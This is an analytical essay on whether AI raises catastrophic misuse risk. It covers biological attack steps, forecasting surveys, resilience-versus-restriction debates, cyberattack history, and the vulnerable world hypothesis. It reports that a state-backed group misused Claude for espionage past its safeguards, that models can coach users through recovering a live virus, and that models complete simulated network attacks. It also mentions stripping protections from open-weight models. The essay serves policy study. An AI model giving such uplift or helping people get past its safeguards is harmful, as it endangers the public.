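Nearly all the evidence on the last three steps of an attack comes from paper exercises. An AI model may predict whether a weapon will work, but a group that trusts the prediction without testing it could repeat Aum Shinrikyo's mistake of producing large quantities of something harmless. The table compares the evidence at each step.

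| Step | Where AI helps | What it leaves to the attacker | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Answering questions, planning, finding errors | Manual work and spotting bad advice | Good at a computer, one large trial in a laboratory |
| Materials | Planning purchases | Getting suppliers to sell | Developers' exercises and computer tests |
| Production | Faster progress through some tasks | Finishing, and producing larger quantities | The same trial, with a harmless virus |
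| Testing | Predicting results | Finding out whether the weapon works | Weak, from paper exercises |
| Delivery | Planning | Carrying it out | Weak, from paper exercises |
| Staying undetected | Advice on secrecy, less need for accomplices | Purchases and behaviour that others may notice | Weak, from paper exercises and a few cases |

Developers have good reasons not to publish the details of exercises about delivery or secrecy, but without those details outsiders can't judge how realistic the exercises were. The premise that AI helps with only a few steps is already doubtful for planning, because AI can give some advice about all six. It is much better supported for physical work.

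### Whether physical work remains the bottleneck

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle. Most of the advice AI gives has long been available in libraries, while growing, purifying and releasing a dangerous agent takes practice, equipment and time. One very hard step would limit what AI's help with the others could achieve. Chan and colleagues partly support this argument, concluding that AI uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks. They note that no published study has shown an AI-designed new human pathogen working in experiments.

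One reply is that AI can coach people through physical work. An analysis that Chan and colleagues cite contends that others have overstated how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is, and reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. Accurate guidance would remove one problem that held back novices in the 2025 trial, who often received wrong answers. Novices may still lack the manual skill to follow it, and repeating the trial with current models would help settle whether they can.

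Another reply is that attackers might not do the physical work themselves. They could use a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. NTI reports that such laboratories and other automated platforms are making experiments much easier to do and removing the need for years of hands-on training. It thinks they may allow fully automated research within a decade. Chan and colleagues describe early demonstrations in which a robot correctly assembled DNA using instructions an AI model had written, and another system grew cells about as well as people do.

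Outsourcing also gives defenders another chance to prevent misuse, because the operator of a cloud laboratory can check its customers and refuse suspicious work, as a DNA supplier can. But an automated laboratory may have no technician to notice something wrong, so NTI wants the designers of these laboratories to build in safeguards. The demonstrations took place in well-equipped laboratories and do not show that a criminal could quietly hire one.

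The sceptics' case is weaker for attackers who already have some of the skills. A group with a trained biologist needs less coaching than a novice, and Chan and colleagues think organised groups can turn better information into practical ability by pooling skills and equipment. Experts have become more concerned about such uses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which warned that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. The statement gives its signatories' opinion without measuring how much has changed.

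### How forecasters estimate the risk

In a 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI reached certain abilities, and if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

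The middle column of the table gives the median expert's answers. The last column gives the calculated chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years if the annual risk stayed the same.

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
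| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% | 4% |

The safeguards in the last row are protections that stop users from tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, and a legal requirement that DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. The study's questions also covered requiring companies to keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody could download them and remove the protections.

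Defenders of the strong form can point to the baseline, which implies a 97% chance of a decade without such an epidemic. The study supports the conditional form even more, because the experts thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk. Critics can answer that the same experts expected certain AI abilities to raise the risk fivefold. Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but the institute found that o3 had done so by April 2025.

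Taken literally, the last finding would put the current estimate at 1.5%. However, the median was again 0.3% when Parry and colleagues later surveyed the 77 forecasters, before the trial results came out. The panels had different members, so the surveys do not show people changing their minds, but they suggest that forecasters may raise their estimates less after AI passes a test than they had predicted they would.

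The trial's disappointing result for AI lowered the median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2% among the 65 people who answered again. They said they would raise their estimates, to a median of 0.7%, if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A fivefold gain in novices' laboratory success rate would therefore raise the median estimate less than fivefold, presumably because an epidemic requires other steps as well.

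None of these figures is a precise estimate of misuse. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the annual risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. That survey also counted laboratory accidents as human-caused outbreaks, along with events that caused $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people, so the chance of a deliberate attack that kills at least 100,000 must be lower than its overall estimate. The surveys did not estimate the risk of attacks that kill 60 or 2,000 people.

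The estimate with safeguards also applies to conditions that did not yet exist in late 2026. American law did not require every DNA supplier to screen its orders, and a company cannot take back copies of a model it has released for public download.

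## Whether society can adapt in time

The sixth premise is that society adapts in time. This depends on how fast dangerous capabilities reach people who would misuse them and how fast institutions respond. Safeguards that were still missing in late 2026 can lower the risk only if they arrive soon enough. If an investment in defense starts to work five years after attackers gain a new weapon, a catastrophe can happen during those five years.

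### Why Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for this premise in a 2025 essay and a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, both published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Narayanan and Kapoor observe that an AI model often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. A salesman and someone trying to steal a password might request the same persuasive email to a named employee. The email becomes part of an attack when its sender combines it with other tasks, to which the model has no access. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be "downstream" of the model, where an attack reaches its target. For fraudulent emails, these include spam filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. They accept that a model's refusals hinder casual attackers.

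This reasoning fits fraud better than mass killing, since far fewer people have an innocent reason to ask for help with a weapon than with an email. A company that sees months of someone's conversations also has more context than a model answering a single question.

They then argue against nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI through policies such as export controls on chips, licences for developers, and bans on models whose parameters anyone can download (open-weight models). The 2026 reply calls this approach brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. A leak, a theft or a cheaper training method could defeat it, leaving a country that had relied on it with few other defences. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, but governments could enforce it to some extent because a bomb requires enriched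 uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, and think that adversaries, especially states, can match the leading models within months.

Resilience, by contrast, spreads defences across many organisations and works whether or not an attacker uses AI. For biological attacks, they recommend screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. The 2025 essay groups such policies into four kinds and describes three as worthwhile whatever AI turns out to be: protecting democratic institutions, building up technical expertise in government, and specific measures such as early-warning systems. The fourth kind includes open model releases, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Spreading defences helps less if the organisations all depend on the same few systems.

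Their last argument concerns the offence-defence balance, or whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. A programmer can use AI to find flaws in her own software and fix them before anyone exploits them, and she has better access to that software than an outsider. Google has added language models to its bug-finding tools. If companies trained their models not to look for flaws, defenders would lose this help, while determined attackers could train their own models.

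### What they concede

The 2025 essay predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their 2026 reply that this slowness does not protect against misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without going through "the slow process of organizational adoption".

Defenders, however, do have to go through a slow adoption process. A hospital that wants AI to check its computer systems must choose a product, test it, train staff and satisfy regulators. The 2025 essay argues that organisations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases in practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cybersecurity defenders in critical sectors hesitate to use AI tools because there is no standard way to check their quality, a concern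 that attackers do not share. Slow adoption protects workers from sudden replacement, but it could also leave hospitals and power grids exposed to attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that governments have invested too little in resilience, and call the record "underwhelming". They blame the many points at which someone can block a decision in the American federal government. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by executive order. When they replied, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency rules that both sides of the debate support.

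This is compatible with the conditional claim, but anyone who uses the argument to predict that catastrophe is improbable must also explain why governments will start doing what they have so far failed to do.

### Thompson's doubts

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agrees with much of the 2025 essay and finds that the economic evidence so far fits it. He describes disruption from new technologies as normal. They have often created monopolies, destroyed some jobs, and gone through a chaotic period before regulators caught up. They have also set off contests between attack and defence, such as computer viruses against antivirus software, which settled into a new balance without destroying the world.

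He then asks what would follow if the essay were wrong. People improved all of those earlier technologies, but AI systems might build their own successors, each better at building AI than the last. New abilities could then appear faster than laws and institutions can respond. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who forecasts a 60% chance that this kind of self-improvement will arrive by 2028.

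According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Thompson also thinks AI is abnormal because some of its dangerous abilities are emergent, meaning its developers neither planned nor predicted them. He concludes that governments may need extraordinary powers to keep some products off the market.

Unpredicted AI abilities are a problem for any plan to prepare. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies preparing for unknown incidents as the main challenge for resilience. But some preparations help even against surprises. For example, a hospital's backup generator is useful whether a storm or a hacker cuts the power.

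Clark's forecast is one insider's judgement, but other writers also expect AI to advance quickly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress faces strict speed limits. If it is right, defenders might adopt AI quickly too, so fast progress would not always favour attackers. It would still favour them where defence depends on legislation, building work or clinical trials.

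Narayanan and Kapoor, replying to Thompson, call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not responsible for them, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. They point to the American government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials eventually reversed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The example shows that governments can overreact to a new technology, but it is weaker evidence that they would be overreacting now, because encryption mainly hides what criminals say, whereas AI might help them do things they otherwise could not.

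Limited restrictions can also support resilience by giving defenders time. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, rejects both nationalising AI companies and licensing them like drug makers. But in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* he argues that markets and lawsuits often deal badly with rare catastrophes, so deliberate regulation is often necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that testing models before release, if governments do it well, could help defenders more than attackers.

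### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain that runs from developing a capability, through its spread and use, to an initial harm and then its wider impact. Restrictions on models act on development and spread. Adaptation takes these as given and acts later in the chain, in three ways. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, defence makes such use less likely to cause harm, and remedy reduces the damage that follows.

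One of the paper's examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Avoidance includes international agreements that make it easier to find and prosecute attackers. Defence includes using AI to find and repair flaws in the grid's software and sharing warnings between companies. Remedy includes backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid, and compensation for victims.

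Suppose a country faces 100 attempted attacks a year, 20% succeed, and each success causes a ten-day blackout somewhere. That adds up to 200 days of local blackouts a year. The table shows how this total changes if adaptation lowers all three figures, and if AI then triples the number of attempts and doubles the success rate.

| | Attempts | Share that succeed | Days per blackout | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
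| No adaptation, no AI | 100 | 20% | 10 | 200 |
| Adaptation, no AI | 60 | 10% | 4 | 24 |
| No adaptation, AI | 300 | 40% | 10 | 1,200 |
| Adaptation, AI | 180 | 20% | 4 | 144 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, adaptation prevents most of the harm AI would have caused, but blackouts still become six times as common as they were after adaptation but before AI. A defender of resilience would compare the last two rows, while a critic would compare the second and fourth.

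Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked. They note that societies have adapted to dangers such as road accidents and smoking, but that measures against smoking came decades after its harms were widely understood. They acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than society can solve them, and that this matters most where the damage is permanent.

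Evidence from the last stage of the cycle is scarce. For example, some researchers expect public education about AI to protect people from being manipulated by it, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence for this. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes that even measuring a society's resilience is difficult because so many variables affect the outcome.

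### Worms, bug-finders and NotPetya

Computer security has the longest record of adapting to new forms of attack. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, were an early shock. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003) reports that one worm reached about 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. That was too fast for any human response, but a patch, a software update that closes the flaw, had been available for six months.

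Narayanan and Kapoor concede that computer worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that teenagers could bring down major websites. Software companies responded by making browsers and operating systems safer, paying outsiders to report flaws, and installing patches more reliably, and governments did not restrict access to computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other precedent is automated bug-finding. For years, programs called fuzzers have fed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail, and they find flaws on a scale no person can match. Anyone, including attackers, could download these programs, but they came to be used mainly for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that society has already adapted to one jump to superhuman bug-finding and may be able to adapt to another.

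The inference leaves out the skill that earlier tools still required. A fuzzer reports that a program crashed, but a skilled person usually has to work out whether and how an attacker could exploit the crash. If AI does that work too, attackers no longer need the skill that limited what most of them could do with earlier tools.

Adaptation also failed badly in June 2017. NotPetya, a destructive program that the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, entered Ukrainian companies through an update to accounting software and spread around the world. It stopped work at the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among many others. Andy Greenberg, writing in *Wired* (2018), cites a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage.

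On March 14, 105 days before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw that the malware exploited. In May, a different worm, WannaCry, used the same flaw to disrupt British hospitals. Many organisations still had unpatched machines when NotPetya struck, and it could also use stolen passwords to reach patched ones. Maersk's recovery depended partly on luck. According to Greenberg, one of its offices in Ghana held the only surviving copy of essential network data, because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack.

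NotPetya caused no confirmed deaths, so it falls below all three thresholds. But it cost about $10 billion, and California counts $1 billion in property damage as catastrophic, so it would qualify there if its costs count as property damage. A state carried out the attack without modern AI. The probability of catastrophic AI misuse in cyberspace therefore depends on whether AI enables small groups to carry out such an attack, and on whether only deaths count toward a catastrophe.

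### Cyberattacks that used AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The attackers got into a small number of them. The company estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, and that people had stepped in only for important decisions. It also said that Claude had sometimes given the attackers passwords that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account.

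The case supports both sides. A commercial model with safeguards carried out most of a real espionage campaign, which weakens the idea that refusals protect the public. But the company detected the campaign, banned the accounts and warned the victims, which it could not have done if the attackers had run a model on their own machines.

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known case of AI carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish by itself. It attributed this to AI's unreliability in long sequences of steps, where models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from simple errors. Models became more reliable within months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AI completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, and the best result in May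 was 6 of 10.

With so few runs, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. A difference at least that large would appear about 37% of the time even if the true success rate had not changed. The more important result is that AI completed the sequence at all. If it had a 50% chance at each of 32 independent steps, it would succeed about once in 4 billion attempts. To succeed in 3 runs out of 10, it needs a chance of about 96% per step. Mueller's style of reasoning applies poorly to attacks carried out entirely on computers, partly because software can retry a failed step with little effort.

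A simulation cannot show how AI would fare against a company whose staff notice an intruder and respond. Evidence of actual damage is less clear than the test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compiles industry figures showing that attempts to steal identities rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, and that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% in a year. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to the report, AI very probably contributed to the growth of fraudulent emails and deepfakes, but it played a limited role in data theft. Better detection could also explain part of the increases. The report concludes that it is uncertain whether AI has made cyberattacks more frequent or more severe.

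These figures are for attacks and attempts, not deaths. Cyberattacks seldom kill people directly, though they can. A London hospital trust confirmed that a 2024 ransomware attack on a blood-testing company had contributed to one patient's death. Reaching 50 deaths would probably require a long disruption of hospitals, water or power, and the remedies Bernardi and colleagues describe address that kind of harm.

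### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but declined to release it to the public because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access instead through Project Glasswing, an effort to repair flaws that Mythos finds in the world's most important software. According to Ball, the members include Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase. The chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary called in the heads of American banks to discuss the danger to the financial system.

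Glasswing both restricts access to the model and invests in defence, so it does not fit neatly on either side of Thompson's dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor. It depends on a temporary lead, during which only defenders have the model and can repair each flaw it finds before an attacker with similar tools discovers it.

After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a patch, test it and install it on every affected machine, and releasing the patch can itself show attackers where the flaw was. Large companies have staff for this work. Narayanan and Kapoor call Glasswing "important but insufficient" because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices often lack such staff. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing of those systems and to reward people who report flaws in them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the months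 after Mythos as time to prepare for later generations of threats.

### How long defenders have

Any head start that companies give defenders ends, at the latest, when an openly available model can do the same things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* used 2025 data to put the gap between the best closed and open-weight models at less than a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the gap was about four months. The table compares this gap with how long some defences have taken.

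| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Attackers begin using a known serious flaw widely | 5 days |
| Organisations patch half of such flaws | 55 days |
| Open-weight models catch up with closed ones | About 4 months |
| First COVID-19 vaccination outside trials, after scientists published the virus's genome | 11 months |
| Planned delivery of 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine | 13 months |
| California's law on frontier AI, from the first bill to taking effect | 23 months |
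| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months |

The first two figures come from Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* and cover flaws that the US government lists as already exploited by attackers. Both are medians, so many organisations take much longer than 55 days. If the share of unprotected systems halved every 55 days, 94% would still be open to attack on day 5 and about a quarter on day 105, when NotPetya struck. Cutting the halving time to 14 days would leave 78% open on day 5 but less than 1% on day 105. Faster patching therefore helps much more against later attacks than against those in the first few days.

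A well-run company can patch the flaws it knows about in four months, but writing a law or stockpiling supplies takes far longer. The United States ordered its smallpox vaccine in November 2001, soon after the anthrax letters, for delivery by the end of 2002. That schedule was quick because scientists already knew how to vaccinate against smallpox, but regulators did not license the new vaccine until 2007.

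The comparison need not be so unfavorable, because governments can act before a dangerous model appears. Ball points out that people had discussed and forecast expert-level hacking by AI for years before Mythos. Governments that started preparing when those forecasts were made would have had years rather than months. But governments often act only after a visible shock, and the American requirement to screen DNA orders was still unfinished 16 years after the first guidance.

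The four-month figure is also an average over general tests. Open models may trail by more or less in the skills an attacker needs, and attackers can sometimes misuse a closed model on the day it comes out. Developers of open models can slow the spread of the most dangerous skills by leaving harmful material out of the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can be ten times more effective at preventing later tampering than protections added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

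A short lead may not be disastrous if each new capability is only slightly more dangerous than the last. But if closed models keep improving and a defence takes a year to build, a four-month lead gives attackers eight months with each new capability before the defence is ready. Defenders can avoid this gap only by building defences against capabilities that nobody has yet, or by choosing defences that work against every new capability.

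### COVID-19 as a test

The COVID-19 pandemic tested how well the world could cope with a biological shock. Whatever its origin, it required countries to detect the disease, slow its spread, treat the sick and develop a vaccine, as a deliberate epidemic would. It was an easier test in that nobody had to find a culprit or fear a second release.

Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on January 11, 2020. The first volunteer received Moderna's experimental vaccine 65 days later, and Britain began vaccinating the public on December 8, 332 days after the genome was published. Earlier vaccines had usually taken many years to develop. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimates, using a mathematical model, that vaccines prevented about 19.8 million deaths in their first year.

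The COVID-19 vaccines were a remarkable success for resilience, but they came too late to keep the death toll under any of the three thresholds. Reported deaths worldwide passed 100,000 on April 10, 2020, 90 days after the virus's genome was published. Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even if they had met that goal in 2020, more than 100,000 people would already have died.

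Researchers measure the pandemic's full toll by excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond those expected without it. William Msemburi and colleagues (2023), writing for the World Health Organization, estimated about 14.8 million in 2020 and 2021. About 70% of them came in 2021, when vaccines existed but had not reached much of the world. This was partly because the virus had spread further by then, and some people refused a vaccine they could have had. But it also shows that inventing a defence and distributing it are separate tasks, as with software patches.

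Designing the vaccine took much less time than testing and manufacturing it, so AI that designs vaccines faster would save little time unless it also sped up trials and manufacturing. Measures that need no new invention, such as stocks of good masks and cleaner indoor air, could help during the first 90 days, but only if they are already in place, which depends on governments funding them before a crisis.

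The pandemic also showed how poorly people understood their own preparedness. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the world and Britain second, yet both had far more deaths per capita than New Zealand, which ranked much lower. However, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found that, after adjusting for age and under-reporting, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, with the United States as a clear exception. Laboratories and plans apparently help on average, but they do not guarantee that a government will use them well.

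A deliberate epidemic might be milder than COVID-19 or far worse. The pandemic suggests that if a disease spread as easily as COVID-19, society would adapt too late to keep deaths below 100,000, the highest threshold. Adapting can still make the difference between 200,000 deaths and 20 million.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Some technologies might enable harm too quickly for any amount of resilience to keep up. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

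His main illustration is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make from common materials. If only one in 10 million of the world's 8 billion people wanted to use such a weapon, that would be 800 people. Police would have to stop nearly all of them, and emergency services could not restore a city after an attack. Defence and remedy, as Bernardi and colleagues use the terms, would fail, and only avoidance would remain.

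Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from committing crimes, no authority can solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, which today would be about 1.2 billion people. An attack could therefore exceed the threshold of 100,000 deaths many times over and still fall far short of devastation in this sense.

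Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he considers several possible responses, including slowing the development of dangerous technologies, much more effective policing and stronger global governance. He describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device that monitors them constantly, and he acknowledges that such surveillance could help a tyrant take and keep power.

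One reply, based on that last danger, is that a world government with complete surveillance would be a single institution whose failure or capture could harm everyone, so it might be worse than a modest risk of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar objection, on a smaller scale, to restricting AI. They ask those who favour restrictions where they would stop, and expect the restrictions to grow with every advance.

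Another reply is that the order of inventions matters. Bostrom himself supports developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend using the most advanced AI for defence while widely available systems lag behind. A world that already had clean indoor air and rapid vaccines might survive a biological invention that would devastate today's world. This works only where a defence is physically possible, and nothing comparable protects a city from a nuclear explosion.

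Another reply is that nobody has shown AI to be a black ball. The nuclear example is frightening because it removes every physical obstacle, whereas a person with an AI model still has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and deliver the weapon. As long as those steps stay hard and governments keep guarding them, AI does not create the world Bostrom imagined. This reply is convincing for the 2025 AI systems that researchers have tested in laboratories, but it is weaker for the future, because automated laboratories could make some of the physical work easier too.

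Bostrom's argument weakens one common reason for confidence, that society has adapted to every dangerous technology so far. Worms, fuzzers and encryption all left people time to respond, and a civilisation that had met a technology that left no time might not be around to study its history. This limits what the historical record can prove, but it gives no positive reason to think that the next invention will be the exception, and the same point would have applied to electricity.
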